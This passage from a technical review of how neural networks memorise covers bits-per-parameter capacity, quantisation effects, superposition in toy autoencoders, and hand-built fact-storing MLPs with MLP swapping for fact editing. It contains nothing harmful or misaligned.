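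Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that their models stored 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They trained on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, with some sequences appearing far more often than others. When they trained 12-layer models, the most common sequence appeared about four million times and the rarest about 40 times, so much of the training was on sequences the model had already stored. They also counted a sequence as fully stored if the model predicted at least 90% of its bits correctly, and as not stored otherwise. A measure based on compression would have counted sequences on either side of this threshold as partly stored.

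The same experiment is relevant to Attri and Guth's puzzling result that each random label takes fewer presentations to learn when there are more labels. After 40,000 steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Their largest one-layer models could memorise some new sequences after a single presentation. Training on random sequences had evidently taught the models something they could reuse to store new ones. In the one-layer models, the attention layer learned to produce outputs that let a simple classifier tell new sequences apart.

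Two informal experiments used simpler networks. *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, a 2025 blog post, describes a small MLP that learns a random table of zeros and ones, with one entry for every pair of input symbols. The MLP could fit the whole table with about half as many parameters as entries, or about two bits per parameter. The best solution constructed by hand in the post stored 1.58 bits per parameter. Liu (2026), in *Memory 2*, gave random inputs random labels from ten classes and measured 2.4 bits per parameter for a two-layer MLP, but only one for a linear model. Changing the non-linear function in the neurons also changed the capacity.

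Storage per parameter also depends on the kind of layer. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model with fixed weights. Adapters of about 37,000 parameters stored 3.06 bits per parameter when attached to the MLP layers but 2.03 when attached to the attention layers. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li found that transformers without MLP layers came close to two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, so attention layers can evidently store facts too, given enough training.

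| Study | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random token strings | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token strings | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | Random token strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Liu, two-layer MLP | Random labels in ten classes | 2.4 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | 2 (1,000 exposures), 1 (100 exposures) |
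| *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* | Random table of zeros and ones | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per four tokens | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary sequences | 0.5 to 1 |

Random labels for CIFAR-10 contain 166,100 bits, which would need about 46,000 parameters at 3.6 bits each, or about 212,000 at 0.785. Zhang and colleagues' one-layer MLP would then need about 20 or 90 neurons instead of 512. Their explicit construction has 102,352 weights, which is between the two estimates. Both estimates assume that a constant measured on transformers also holds for image classifiers, and none of these studies tests that. An image classifier might need more parameters than either estimate, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and many first-layer weights may therefore be partly redundant.

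### Lower precision and mixtures of experts

Companies often quantise language models, which means rounding the weights to a few bits each to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding their trained models to 8 bits per weight did not reduce their capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it from 2 to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, instead trained models at low precision from the start, using the same kind of biographies. The table gives bits per parameter for their models with about 25 million parameters. The two columns differ only in how the learning rate, the size of each training step, falls over time.

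| Precision of weights | Gradual decay | Short decay at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Three possible values | 0.16 | 0.41 |

A weight with three possible values can hold at most log2(3), or about 1.58 bits, so even the better schedule leaves most of the theoretical capacity unused. With gradual decay, these models stored much more at first, then seemed to lose most of it late in training.

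The apparent drop in capacity came from a single attribute, the month of birth. The models never learned to predict it, but the output weights for the twelve months kept growing, so the models assigned extremely high probabilities to months that were only guesses. The resulting loss was so large that it cancelled much of the measured capacity from the other facts, although the models predicted those as well as before. Paudel and Sheshappanavar note that Morris and colleagues' compression method shows no such drop, and leave open how much knowledge the models actually lost. The short decay improved the capacity of the three-value models by a factor of 2.7 on their main measure, but only 1.2 with the compression method. A bits-per-parameter figure can therefore change severalfold with the learning-rate schedule, and part of that change can come from the formula used to calculate it.

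Quantisation harms some abilities more than others. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that a model with 410 million parameters lost nearly three-quarters of its word-for-word recall when quantised to 4 bits, but a little under half of its general ability to predict text.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of several alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li trained such models with 32 experts, which used only 8.8% of their parameters for any one token. Counting all the parameters, their capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models, so experts can store facts even though most tokens don't pass through them. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) also suggests that a model's knowledge depends on how many parameters it stores rather than how many it uses per token, but its evidence comes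 from only two heavily quantised models.

### Does the scaling carry over, or the constant?

The evidence better supports capacity growing linearly with the number of parameters. This linear scaling appears with random strings, random labels and invented facts, in models with one layer and in models with twelve. However, when Liu widened the hidden layers of a three-layer MLP but kept the input size fixed, capacity grew with the width while the number of parameters grew with the square of the width. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's three-value models stored fewer bits per parameter as they got larger under gradual decay, but under the short decay they stored a roughly constant share of what 16-bit models stored. Linear scaling seems to hold when a model grows in the usual proportions and its training stays stable.

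The constant carries over much less well. Tan and colleagues reproduced the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter using nearly the same task and long enough training, but other tasks and training recipes give anything from 0.5 to 2.4. This limits what anyone can infer from the constant alone. For example, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the undisclosed parameter counts of models by testing how many obscure facts they have stored. In a calculation of this kind, assuming 3.6 bits per parameter would give little more than half as many parameters as assuming 2. Calibrating on models of known size would avoid the need to choose a constant, provided that the undisclosed model was trained similarly.

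The constant is even harder to apply to real training data. When seven-eighths of Allen-Zhu and Li's training text was junk, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Adding a special token at the start of the useful passages reduced the drop to a factor of two. The amount of useful knowledge a model stores therefore depends on what else is in its training data and on whether the model can distinguish the useful text from the rest.

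Capacity is also only an upper limit, and ordinary training may use far less of it. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. At two bits per parameter, it had room for over four million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, it stored about 57 bits and reached the same accuracy. In another task, they put random two-digit codes in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in these codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely guessed a code correctly and so received almost no reward for it.

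## How a two-dimensional autoencoder stores single examples

Bits per parameter measure how much a network stores, but they don't explain how its weights store it. A network usually has far fewer neurons than items to store, as with the ResNet-9 that memorised 5,000 wrong labels, so the items have to share neurons. One explanation of how they do this is superposition, in which the network gives items overlapping directions so that it can hold more items than it has neurons or dimensions. Researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in a network so small that they could draw everything it stored as arrows on a flat page. The network stored the examples themselves when it was trained on few of them, and the features that made up the examples when it was trained on many.

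### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of an input, such as "mentions a dog" in a piece of text. Features are sparse if each one is absent, with a value of zero, from most inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a simple case in which three features share two dimensions. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart:

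w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The autoencoder stores an input by multiplying each feature's arrow by the feature's value and adding the results, which leaves two numbers. To read a feature back, it multiplies each of those numbers by the matching coordinate of the feature's arrow, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

| Feature values | Stored numbers | Sums | Values read back |
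|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.4, 0.69 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The autoencoder reconstructs a single active feature exactly. It reconstructs two equally active features at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity. If each feature is active in one input in a thousand, independently of the others, two of the three are active together in about three inputs in a million.

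### The network and its training data

The Anthropic network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022). It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow layer:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is a list of 10,000 feature values, and h is the pair of numbers that the network keeps. Each of the 10,000 columns of W is the arrow for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reconstructs the feature values from the same arrows. The network then adds an adjustable constant (a bias) from b to each result, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

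Elhage and colleagues had trained such networks on unlimited fresh data. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues instead used a fixed training set of T examples. They set each feature to zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise drew its value uniformly from 0 to 1, so examples had ten nonzero features on average. They then rescaled every example to length 1. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between x and x′, so a network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1.

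### From polygons of examples to a pentagon of features

With a small training set, the feature arrows were scattered irregularly. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted h for each training example, the points for T examples formed the corners of a regular polygon, such as a pentagon when T was five.

A short calculation shows how this can work. Two examples rarely have an active feature in common when there are 10,000 features, so suppose that none do. Let every feature point in the direction of the one example that contains it, with a length proportional to its value there. Each example then gets a point at distance s from the centre. When the network reads out the features of an example at an angle θ from the current one, their values are multiplied by

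max(s² cos θ − c, 0),

where c comes from the biases. For the current example, θ is zero and the result should be 1. For its nearest neighbours, θ is 360°/T and the result should be 0. Solving for s gives

s² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)).

For five examples, s² is about 1.45 and c about 0.45. For 100 examples, they are about 507 and 506, so the network has to subtract one large number from another to get 1. With unlimited precision, it could store any number of such examples in two dimensions. But training penalised large weights, and Henighan and colleagues found that the points lay further from the centre as T increased to about 30, then closer to it in larger training sets.

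With a large training set, the picture was reversed. Five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest.

### Measuring the shift

To track the change, Henighan and colleagues calculated what fraction of a dimension each example has to itself:

D = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²,

where ĥᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of example i, and the sum includes example i itself. For three points of equal length at 120 degrees, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3. For a polygon with T corners it is 2/T, so five examples get 0.4 of a dimension each and 100 examples get 0.02. The same formula works for features, with the columns of W in place of the examples' points. The five features in the pentagon scored somewhat less than 0.4, probably because the small arrows of the other 9,995 features add up.

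In small training sets, the examples' scores followed 2/T and the features' scores were low. In large ones, the five features scored high and everything else scored low. In the stage between, neither examples nor features formed a regular shape. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three stages, but at different training set sizes. The table uses Jermyn's comparison, which Henighan and colleagues published with their paper.

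| | Original experiment | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered stage begins | About 700 examples | About 100 examples |
| Features take over | About 5,000 examples | About 20,000 examples |
| Test loss in between | About 1.01 | Up to 5,000 |

Nobody found the cause of these differences, though the original researchers suspected a training setting.

Test loss was highest in the disordered stage, so more data made the network worse before making it better. This is double descent without any wrong labels, and Henighan and colleagues suggest that errors from compressing 10,000 features into two numbers act as the noise instead. They also saw the effect with more than two dimensions. In networks with four, it grew with longer training and vanished under strong weight decay.

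A loss of 1.01 is slightly worse than outputting nothing at all. Even the networks that "generalise" are barely useful in two dimensions, because rebuilding five of 10,000 equally common features perfectly would lower the loss by only 0.05%. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied wider versions and found that ignoring most features is peculiar to narrow ones. Above a certain width, the network gives every feature a sizeable arrow. This width grows roughly as

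E ln(n/E),

where n is the number of features and E the average number active at once. For 10,000 features with ten active, it comes to about 70 dimensions, up to a constant factor.

### What makes features take over

Jermyn tested two explanations for why the network switches from storing examples to storing features. The first is that it runs out of room for examples. If so, stronger weight decay should make the switch happen earlier, because it limits how far the points can be from the origin, but it had no visible effect. The second is that a network can distinguish features only after each has appeared several times in different combinations. When Jermyn varied how often features occurred, the switch came when each had appeared about ten times in the training set, regardless of its frequency.

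This complicates Morris and colleagues' suggestion that language models begin to generalise once their capacity is full. In the toy network, the number of times a feature appears seems to matter more than the capacity left for storing examples. However, weight decay varies that capacity only indirectly, and Jermyn's results were less clear-cut in networks with more dimensions.

A network can also store examples and features together. In a training set of 30,000, Jermyn included one example five times. It took a place beside four features and displaced the fifth. When more than five examples were repeated often enough, five of them displaced all the features. A rough calculation predicts the number of copies needed:

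1. A feature that is active with probability p appears about Tp times in the training set, so storing it helps about Tp times.
2. An example contains about np active features. Storing an example that occurs R times therefore helps with about Rnp feature values.
3. Storing the example is worth more when Rnp exceeds Tp, or R > T/n.

The frequency p cancels out. In the larger training sets, the measured boundary was close to R = 0.4T/n, but in smaller ones the network needed more copies than this. The calculation gives a reason duplicated examples might stay memorised in a network that otherwise generalises.

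### Hobbhahn's versions

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, reran the experiment with 1,000 features instead of 10,000 and made each one active ten times as often. Hobbhahn's *More Findings on Maximal Data Dimension* reports that test loss peaked at a training set one-tenth the size. Hobbhahn attributes this to the smaller number of features, but Jermyn's rule would predict the same shift from their higher frequency alone.

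Hobbhahn also found double descent in two other versions that more closely resemble parts of a language model. One was a two-layer MLP with a ReLU between the layers and separate weights in each. The other imitated a language model's output layer and used the usual classification loss. In the MLP, the ring of examples often turned into a horseshoe, because the biases had to push the points into the region where both numbers are positive. Some plots also had a square patch of arrows for features that never occurred in the training set and so kept their starting weights. The patch was round when the starting weights were drawn from a bell curve.

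Hobbhahn also tested how many features different networks could rebuild. A network with no ReLU in the middle could rebuild a practically unlimited number when only one feature was active at a time. When every feature was active and some mattered more than others, a network could rebuild only about as many as it had neurons. Adding a ReLU between the layers also made the task harder. When an MLP had to recover features from a random mixture, the number of hidden neurons set the limit, and the size of the mixture hardly mattered. A language model's MLP layers have a non-linear function in the middle, so we shouldn't expect them to have the near-unlimited storage of the simplest toy model.

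### Looking for memorised pictures

Hobbhahn hoped that understanding memorisation would make it easier to detect backdoors. A method that finds specially treated examples might find those too.

Chris Olah, one of the Anthropic researchers, had proposed such a method. For each training example, search for the direction v that best separates it from the others, and calculate

D* = max over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)².

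A high score means that the example has a direction nearly to itself. Olah calculated this score on an MNIST classifier with 512 hidden neurons. Most digits had similar scores, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to look strange. Olah thought they might be memorised, but warned that superposition could make special cases harder to detect.

Hobbhahn reproduced the scores and found a serious problem with this interpretation. The scores barely changed during training, and even a network with random starting weights ranked the digits in much the same order. An untrained network can't have memorised anything, so a high score may just mean that a picture is unusual. In the main MNIST test, misclassified training digits were also spread evenly over the range of scores, although Hobbhahn had expected them to score low.

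*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) applied the original measures to networks with four layers of 2,000 neurons, with shuffled data as a control. The score for examples did not distinguish the cases. The score for features showed some differences, but they disappeared in deeper layers.

### Why random labels are different

The toy examples are combinations of real features, so a network that has learned those features can rebuild a new example. No features predict random labels, so a network trained on them can't switch from storing examples to storing predictive features. Only the small-data stage resembles random-label training, and even there the autoencoder has to reproduce its input, while a classifier has to output a label unrelated to its input.

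The toy results also depended on careful training. Henighan and colleagues used 50,000 updates, each on the whole training set, with a learning rate that gradually fell to zero. They thought all three choices mattered. Some runs got stuck with the examples on two circles of different sizes, so in some experiments they trained several networks and kept the one with the lowest training loss. These problems were much smaller with more than three dimensions.

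### Evidence from larger networks

The best evidence that the shift also happens in larger networks comes from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) first trained a two-layer network to remove noise from photographs of faces. With five training photographs, the weights of individual neurons became copies of the photographs. With 10,000, the weights captured patterns that many faces share. When the training set included duplicates of some photographs, the network stored those as copies and learned shared patterns from the rest, much as Jermyn's networks had.

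They then examined three full-sized image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Memorised pictures strongly activated a few neurons, while new pictures produced more even activity. A detector based on this difference caught 91% to 98% of memorised pictures, with a 1% false alarm rate.

This supports the shift from examples to shared structure, but not the claim that networks store examples in superposition. The two-layer network had at least as many neurons as memorised photographs, so each photograph could have its own neuron. Henighan and colleagues had expected networks to avoid this arrangement because it wastes neurons.

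Diffusion models may have a similar middle stage. *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) reports that as the training set grows, these models first reproduce training pictures, then produce a limited set of new ones, and finally generalise fully.

Whether a network memorises its examples depends on training time as well as the amount of data. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes diffusion models with about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures. The models generalised at first and memorised their training pictures later. Jermyn had seen something similar in the toy network, where some runs with 10,000 examples briefly learned features and then lost them.

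The evidence for language models is about features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy networks with 10,240 features and up to 1,024 dimensions, and varied the strength of superposition with weight decay. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that the same research found strong superposition in four families of open language models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many features a network represents and reports a sharp consolidation during grokking, the delayed start of generalisation. This would be consistent with shared features replacing ones that each stood for a single example, but we can't tell from a count of features whether the earlier ones did.

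## Writing the weights of a lookup table by hand

Anyone who understands how a network stores random labels should be able to calculate its weights directly from the labels, without training. The resulting network should store about as many labels as gradient descent fits into the same number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues' 2n + d construction can store any list of labels, but it uses one neuron per example and may need extremely precise weights. Newer constructions are far more compact, but the best published ones still need several times as many parameters as a trained network.

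### A challenge with random pairs

In 2026, Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq turned this test into an open challenge. Each item to store, which they call a fact, is a pair of input tokens with an arbitrary label. A short program lists all possible pairs, shuffles them, keeps as many as the experiment needs and assigns the labels as evenly as possible.

Contestants may calculate the weights by any method except gradient descent or another general-purpose optimiser, because an optimiser can find weights that work without anyone learning why they work. The score is the largest number of facts that a network of a given size can store with either all or at least 90% of the labels right.

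Linsefors and Bushnaq expect much of the information in a language model to be memorised facts rather than general rules. They hope that writing efficient lookup weights by hand will make it easier to work out what trained weights are doing.

### The MLP stores and attention mixes

They first needed to know which parts of a transformer matter for this task. They took a one-layer transformer, made every part optional, and trained a model with each combination of parts. For each combination, they searched for the largest number of facts that at least one of 11 training runs could learn without error.

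The MLP mattered most, letting a network store 60% to 373% more facts, depending on the other parts. Networks usually stored 8% to 39% more facts when attention took a fixed, equal share from both tokens than when it learned how much to take from each. They did better still without attention, when the network added a list of numbers for the first token to a list for the second. Learned attention could have reached equal shares, so it must have been harder to train. In this task, attention seems to do nothing beyond mixing the two tokens.

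These figures measure how much a network stores after training, which can be less than it could hold. One combination of parts stored almost as little as a network without an MLP. When another researcher gave it the weights of a similar network trained without normalisation, it got all 672 facts right, although it had never got more than 504 right through its own training. So a hand-written network might even store more facts than a trained one.

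For the challenge itself, Linsefors and Bushnaq removed everything but the MLP. If the input is first token s and second token t, the score of label ℓ is

score(ℓ) = Σⱼ uₗⱼ · max(aⱼ(s) + bⱼ(t), 0).

Neuron j adds up one weight for each input token and applies a ReLU to the sum. The output weights uₗⱼ turn the neurons' values into a score for each label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. It has fewer neurons than input tokens. In trained networks, the number of facts a network can store grows roughly in proportion to the square of its width, and therefore to its number of weights.

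### Why adding up evidence fails

It would be simpler to skip the neurons and let each token vote for each label. Two tokens and two labels are enough to show why this can't work. Suppose that equal tokens get label A and unequal tokens get label B. Let p(s) and q(t) be the votes of the first and second token for A over B. Then the network needs

- p(1) + q(1) > 0 and p(2) + q(2) > 0, for the equal pairs;
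- p(1) + q(2) < 0 and p(2) + q(1) < 0, for the unequal pairs.

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives p(1) + p(2) + q(1) + q(2) > 0. Adding the two in the second line gives p(1) + p(2) + q(1) + q(2) < 0, so no votes can satisfy all four.

One neuron per label isn't enough, because a ReLU only clips the sum and never reverses the order of two sums. Each label's score therefore has to depend on several neurons. If the network has fewer neurons than labels, the labels must share neurons.

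### Labels as sets of silent neurons

Ideally, a label's neurons would be active on its own facts and no others, but a neuron that adds two weights usually can't pick out exactly those pairs. If the neurons are instead always active on the label's own facts and sometimes on others, a wrong label can win with only a few strongly active neurons.

Linsefors and Bushnaq get round this by using silence. A ReLU turns every negative sum into exactly zero, so an active neuron can have any strength but a silent one always gives the same value. Their algorithm has five steps:

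1. Assign a set of neurons to each label, so that all neurons serve about the same number of labels and no two labels share too many.
2. For each neuron, list all the facts whose labels use it. Give a weight of −1 to the most frequent first tokens on this list, and do the same for the second tokens.
3. If a fact on the list still has no −1, give both of its tokens a weight of 0.
4. Give every remaining token a weight of +1.
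5. In the output layer, connect each label to its own neurons with the same negative weight, and set all other output weights to zero.

After step 4, no fact on a neuron's list can give that neuron a sum above zero, so all of a label's neurons output zero on that label's facts. The correct label therefore scores zero, and any wrong label with at least one active neuron scores below zero.

Two neurons per label are enough for the equal-or-unequal task. One of A's neurons gives +1 to first token 1 and second token 2, and −1 to the other two. The other has the opposite signs. B's neurons follow the same recipe for B's pairs. With output weights of −1, the network computes:

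| Pair | Label | A's neurons | B's neurons | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | A | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1, 2 | B | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | B | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | A | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0 | −2 |

Errors occur when all of a wrong label's neurons are silent, so that it ties with the correct label at zero. If each neuron is silent on half of all pairs, independently of the others, a wrong label with ten neurons ties about once in 1,000 cases. Using more neurons per label would make ties rarer, except that each neuron would also serve more labels and have to stay silent on more facts. Linsefors and Bushnaq try several numbers of neurons per label and keep the best.

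At 90% accuracy, trained networks store about 9.7 times as many facts as the hand-coded ones, but the capacity of both grows with size at nearly the same rate. When every label has to be right, the gap reaches about 27-fold and widens as the networks grow. When Linsefors and Bushnaq kept the hand-coded first layer and trained only the output layer, the gap shrank to about 3.5-fold at both levels of accuracy. Random first-layer weights with a trained output layer did much worse, so the hand-coded weights must capture something useful about the facts.

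Trained networks seem to work differently from the hand-coded one, marking labels by patterns of active neurons. When they store only as many facts as the hand-coded network can, their first-layer weights cluster around three values, like the hand-coded −1, 0 and +1. The weights spread out much more when the networks store as many facts as they can.

### Older proofs about storing labels

Older mathematical constructions for storing arbitrary labels in small networks don't fit this task. In 1988, Eric Baum proved that a layer of neurons with on-or-off outputs can store binary labels with about one neuron for every d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. A flat surface can pass through any d examples of one class, and a pair of neurons can detect the thin slice of space around it. This works only if no other example lies on that surface. Token pairs break this condition because,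 for example, all the pairs that begin with token 17 lie on one flat surface.

Gal Vardi and colleagues later proved that a deep network can store N labels with only about √N weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each weight then needs about √N bits of precision, so the total is still about N bits. Ordinary training stores far less in each weight, as the measurements of bits per parameter show.

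### Facts as sums of products

Another family of constructions treats the network as an associative memory. A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of d numbers. Let k be the embedding of a key, such as "France", and v the embedding of its value, "Paris". The outer product vkᵀ is a table with d rows and d columns that contains every number in v multiplied by every number in k. To store F facts, add up their tables:

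W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ.

To look up a query q, multiply W by it:

Wq = v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … + v_F(k_F·q).

The result is a mixture of all the stored values, each weighted by how similar its key is to the query. The network then picks the value whose embedding best matches this mixture.

Suppose two facts have the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). The similarity between the keys is 0.6. A query with the first key gives (1, 0.6), so the correct value scores 1 and the wrong one 0.6. The 1 is the signal, and the 0.6 is cross-talk from the other stored fact. The margin is the correct value's score minus the highest wrong score, here 0.4. With thousands of facts, small amounts of cross-talk add up, and the memory fails once their total exceeds the signal.

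Such a memory can't distinguish equal from unequal tokens either. If the key of a pair records only which token is in each position, the similarity of two pairs is the number of positions in which they agree. For the query (1, 1), the two facts labeled A have similarities of 2 and 0, and the two labeled B have similarities of 1 and 1, so both labels get a total of 2. But if the memory squares each similarity before adding, A gets 4 and B gets 2. The correct label then has the higher total, as it does for the other three pairs.

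An MLP can do this squaring approximately. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use the network

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx),

where ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied number by number. This is a simple version of the gated MLPs in current language models. The matrices A and G are random. Each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input, and on average the resulting features of two inputs are as similar as the square of the inputs' own similarity. Let φ(k) stand for the list of all neuron values for key k. The output matrix is then an ordinary sum of outer products,

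B = v₁φ(k₁)ᵀ + … + v_F φ(k_F)ᵀ,

and nothing needs training. The name "Hebbian" comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

### How many weights a list of facts needs

To store F facts, each with one of F possible values, a network must hold about F log₂F bits. If every weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to F log F. A network that stores a million facts needs about 2,000 times as many weights as one that stores a thousand.

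Eshaan Nichani and colleagues gave an explicit construction for fact-storing MLPs in 2024, but their proof requires about F log¹²F weights. Garcia and colleagues prove that their own construction reaches the minimum rate. If keys and values point in random directions, the smallest margin is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md)),

where m is the number of neurons and C a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is cross-talk. The margin stays positive as long as md is larger than about C²F log F, and the three matrices together have 3md weights.

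"Minimum" here refers to the rate of growth and ignores constant factors. The proof also allows weights of unlimited precision. With limited precision, the number of bits the construction needs grows by another logarithmic factor. Embeddings in real language models aren't spread out randomly, and crowded keys or values increase the cross-talk. Garcia and colleagues derive a correction for this that closely predicted the margins they measured.

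The same Stanford group had reached the minimum rate a year earlier by a different method. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used an encoder to turn each key into a short code and a decoder to expand the code into a value.

The encoder is easiest to understand when each key is a pair of tokens. The pair (i, j) becomes a list with +1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A ReLU gate leaves only neuron i switched on. That neuron multiplies its gate's output by a second weighted sum, which picks out the single weight stored for j. The weight matrix is therefore a lookup table, with a row for each first token and a column for each second token. For other kinds of keys, Dugan and colleagues choose the gates at random and find the remaining weights by solving a system of linear equations, with one equation per fact.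 A solution almost always exists if there are at least as many unknown weights as facts.

This encoder produces one number per key, so a code of several numbers needs several copies of it. About log F numbers are enough, because a random projection to that many dimensions roughly preserves the angles between F lists of numbers. The decoder's output therefore still matches the right value best. Each number in the code requires about 2F weights, so the total is again on the order of F log F.

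How short the code can be depends on how tightly packed the value embeddings are, which Dugan and colleagues measure with a quantity they call decodability. When values are crowded, the right output for a value may not be that value's own embedding. Suppose two values have embeddings (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the network should return the first. An output of (1, 0) scores 1 for the first value and 2 for the second, so the network returns the wrong one. An output of (−1, 0) scores −1 and −2, so the network returns the first value.

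The table compares the constructions with networks of the same kind trained by gradient descent. The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Construction | Gap to trained networks |
|---|---|
| Linsefors and Bushnaq, all weights by hand | 9.7 times fewer facts (at 90% accuracy) |
| Linsefors and Bushnaq, trained output layer | 3.5 times fewer facts |
| Dugan and colleagues, all weights calculated | About 20 times more parameters |
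| Dugan and colleagues, trained encoder and decoder | About 4 times more parameters |
| Garcia and colleagues, best version | 6 to 10 times more parameters |

The best version from Garcia and colleagues calculates all three matrices from the keys and values by least squares instead of choosing them at random, which Linsefors and Bushnaq's challenge would also allow. This suggests that part of the gap comes from cross-talk, which builds up in a plain sum of outer products because each fact is written without regard to the others. Fitting all the facts together cancels some of the cross-talk, and gradient descent does the same kind of joint fitting with more freedom.

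Linsefors and Bushnaq have begun to adapt the construction from Dugan and colleagues to their own task. In early tests, the adapted version stored more than their own networks, including those with a trained output layer, but far less than fully trained ones. They haven't adopted it, because they doubt that gradient descent would ever produce anything like it.

### Room for error inside a transformer

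A standalone MLP can recall a fact with any positive margin. Inside a transformer, the attention layer has to find the key in a sentence and pass it to the MLP. The MLP receives a slightly distorted copy of the key, so a fact with a tiny margin is easily lost.

Garcia and colleagues tested this with sequences of meaningless tokens that contain one key, after which the transformer must output the matching value. They trained the attention layer first, froze it, and inserted trained MLPs of increasing width. The MLPs stored every fact as soon as the smallest margin rose above zero, but the whole transformer reached high accuracy only when the margin was clearly larger. The distortion also grew with the number of meaningless tokens. In a related test, they trained a transformer around a frozen MLP. Their best construction needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP, a smaller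 gap than for MLPs on their own.

Dugan and colleagues had found a related trade-off. Spreading out crowded value embeddings before building the MLP cut the number of parameters by a factor of up to 32, but transformers had more trouble using the resulting MLP. Its output was also more sensitive to small changes in its input. Storing as many facts as possible therefore partly conflicts with storing them in a usable form. A hand-written network that matches a trained one on exact inputs could still perform much worse inside a language model.

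To get a transformer to use a ready-made MLP, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the connections that carry information around the MLP and freeze parts of the attention layer that could otherwise have stored the facts. They then checked where the facts were stored by replacing the MLP with one that held a different list. The transformer's answers followed the new list more than 99% of the time, so it must have been reading them from the MLP.

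### Editing facts by swapping the MLP

The same replacement can edit facts. Existing methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change particular facts by adjusting the weights of a trained MLP, which can damage other facts. MLP swapping instead builds a new MLP from the corrected list of facts and replaces the old one with it, without further training the transformer.

Garcia and colleagues tried this on a one-layer transformer trained on sentences about books and their authors. The editing score combines whether edited facts change, whether other facts stay the same, and whether the edits carry over to reworded prompts. When they changed 10% of the facts, swapping scored 0.999, and the best existing method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.550. The transformer's perplexity on all other words, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose by only 2%. These figures are for MLPs trained by gradient descent.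 With a constructed MLP, swapping scored above 0.98, and the best alternative in that test scored 0.847.

The comparison favours swapping because Dugan and colleagues had a complete list of the facts in the MLP and had trained the transformer around a frozen fact store from the beginning. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model, whose MLPs also do much besides storing facts. Their blog post *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025) presents swapping as a proof of concept, which they hope to extend to models with modular, editable memories.

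### Equal capacity and the same mechanism

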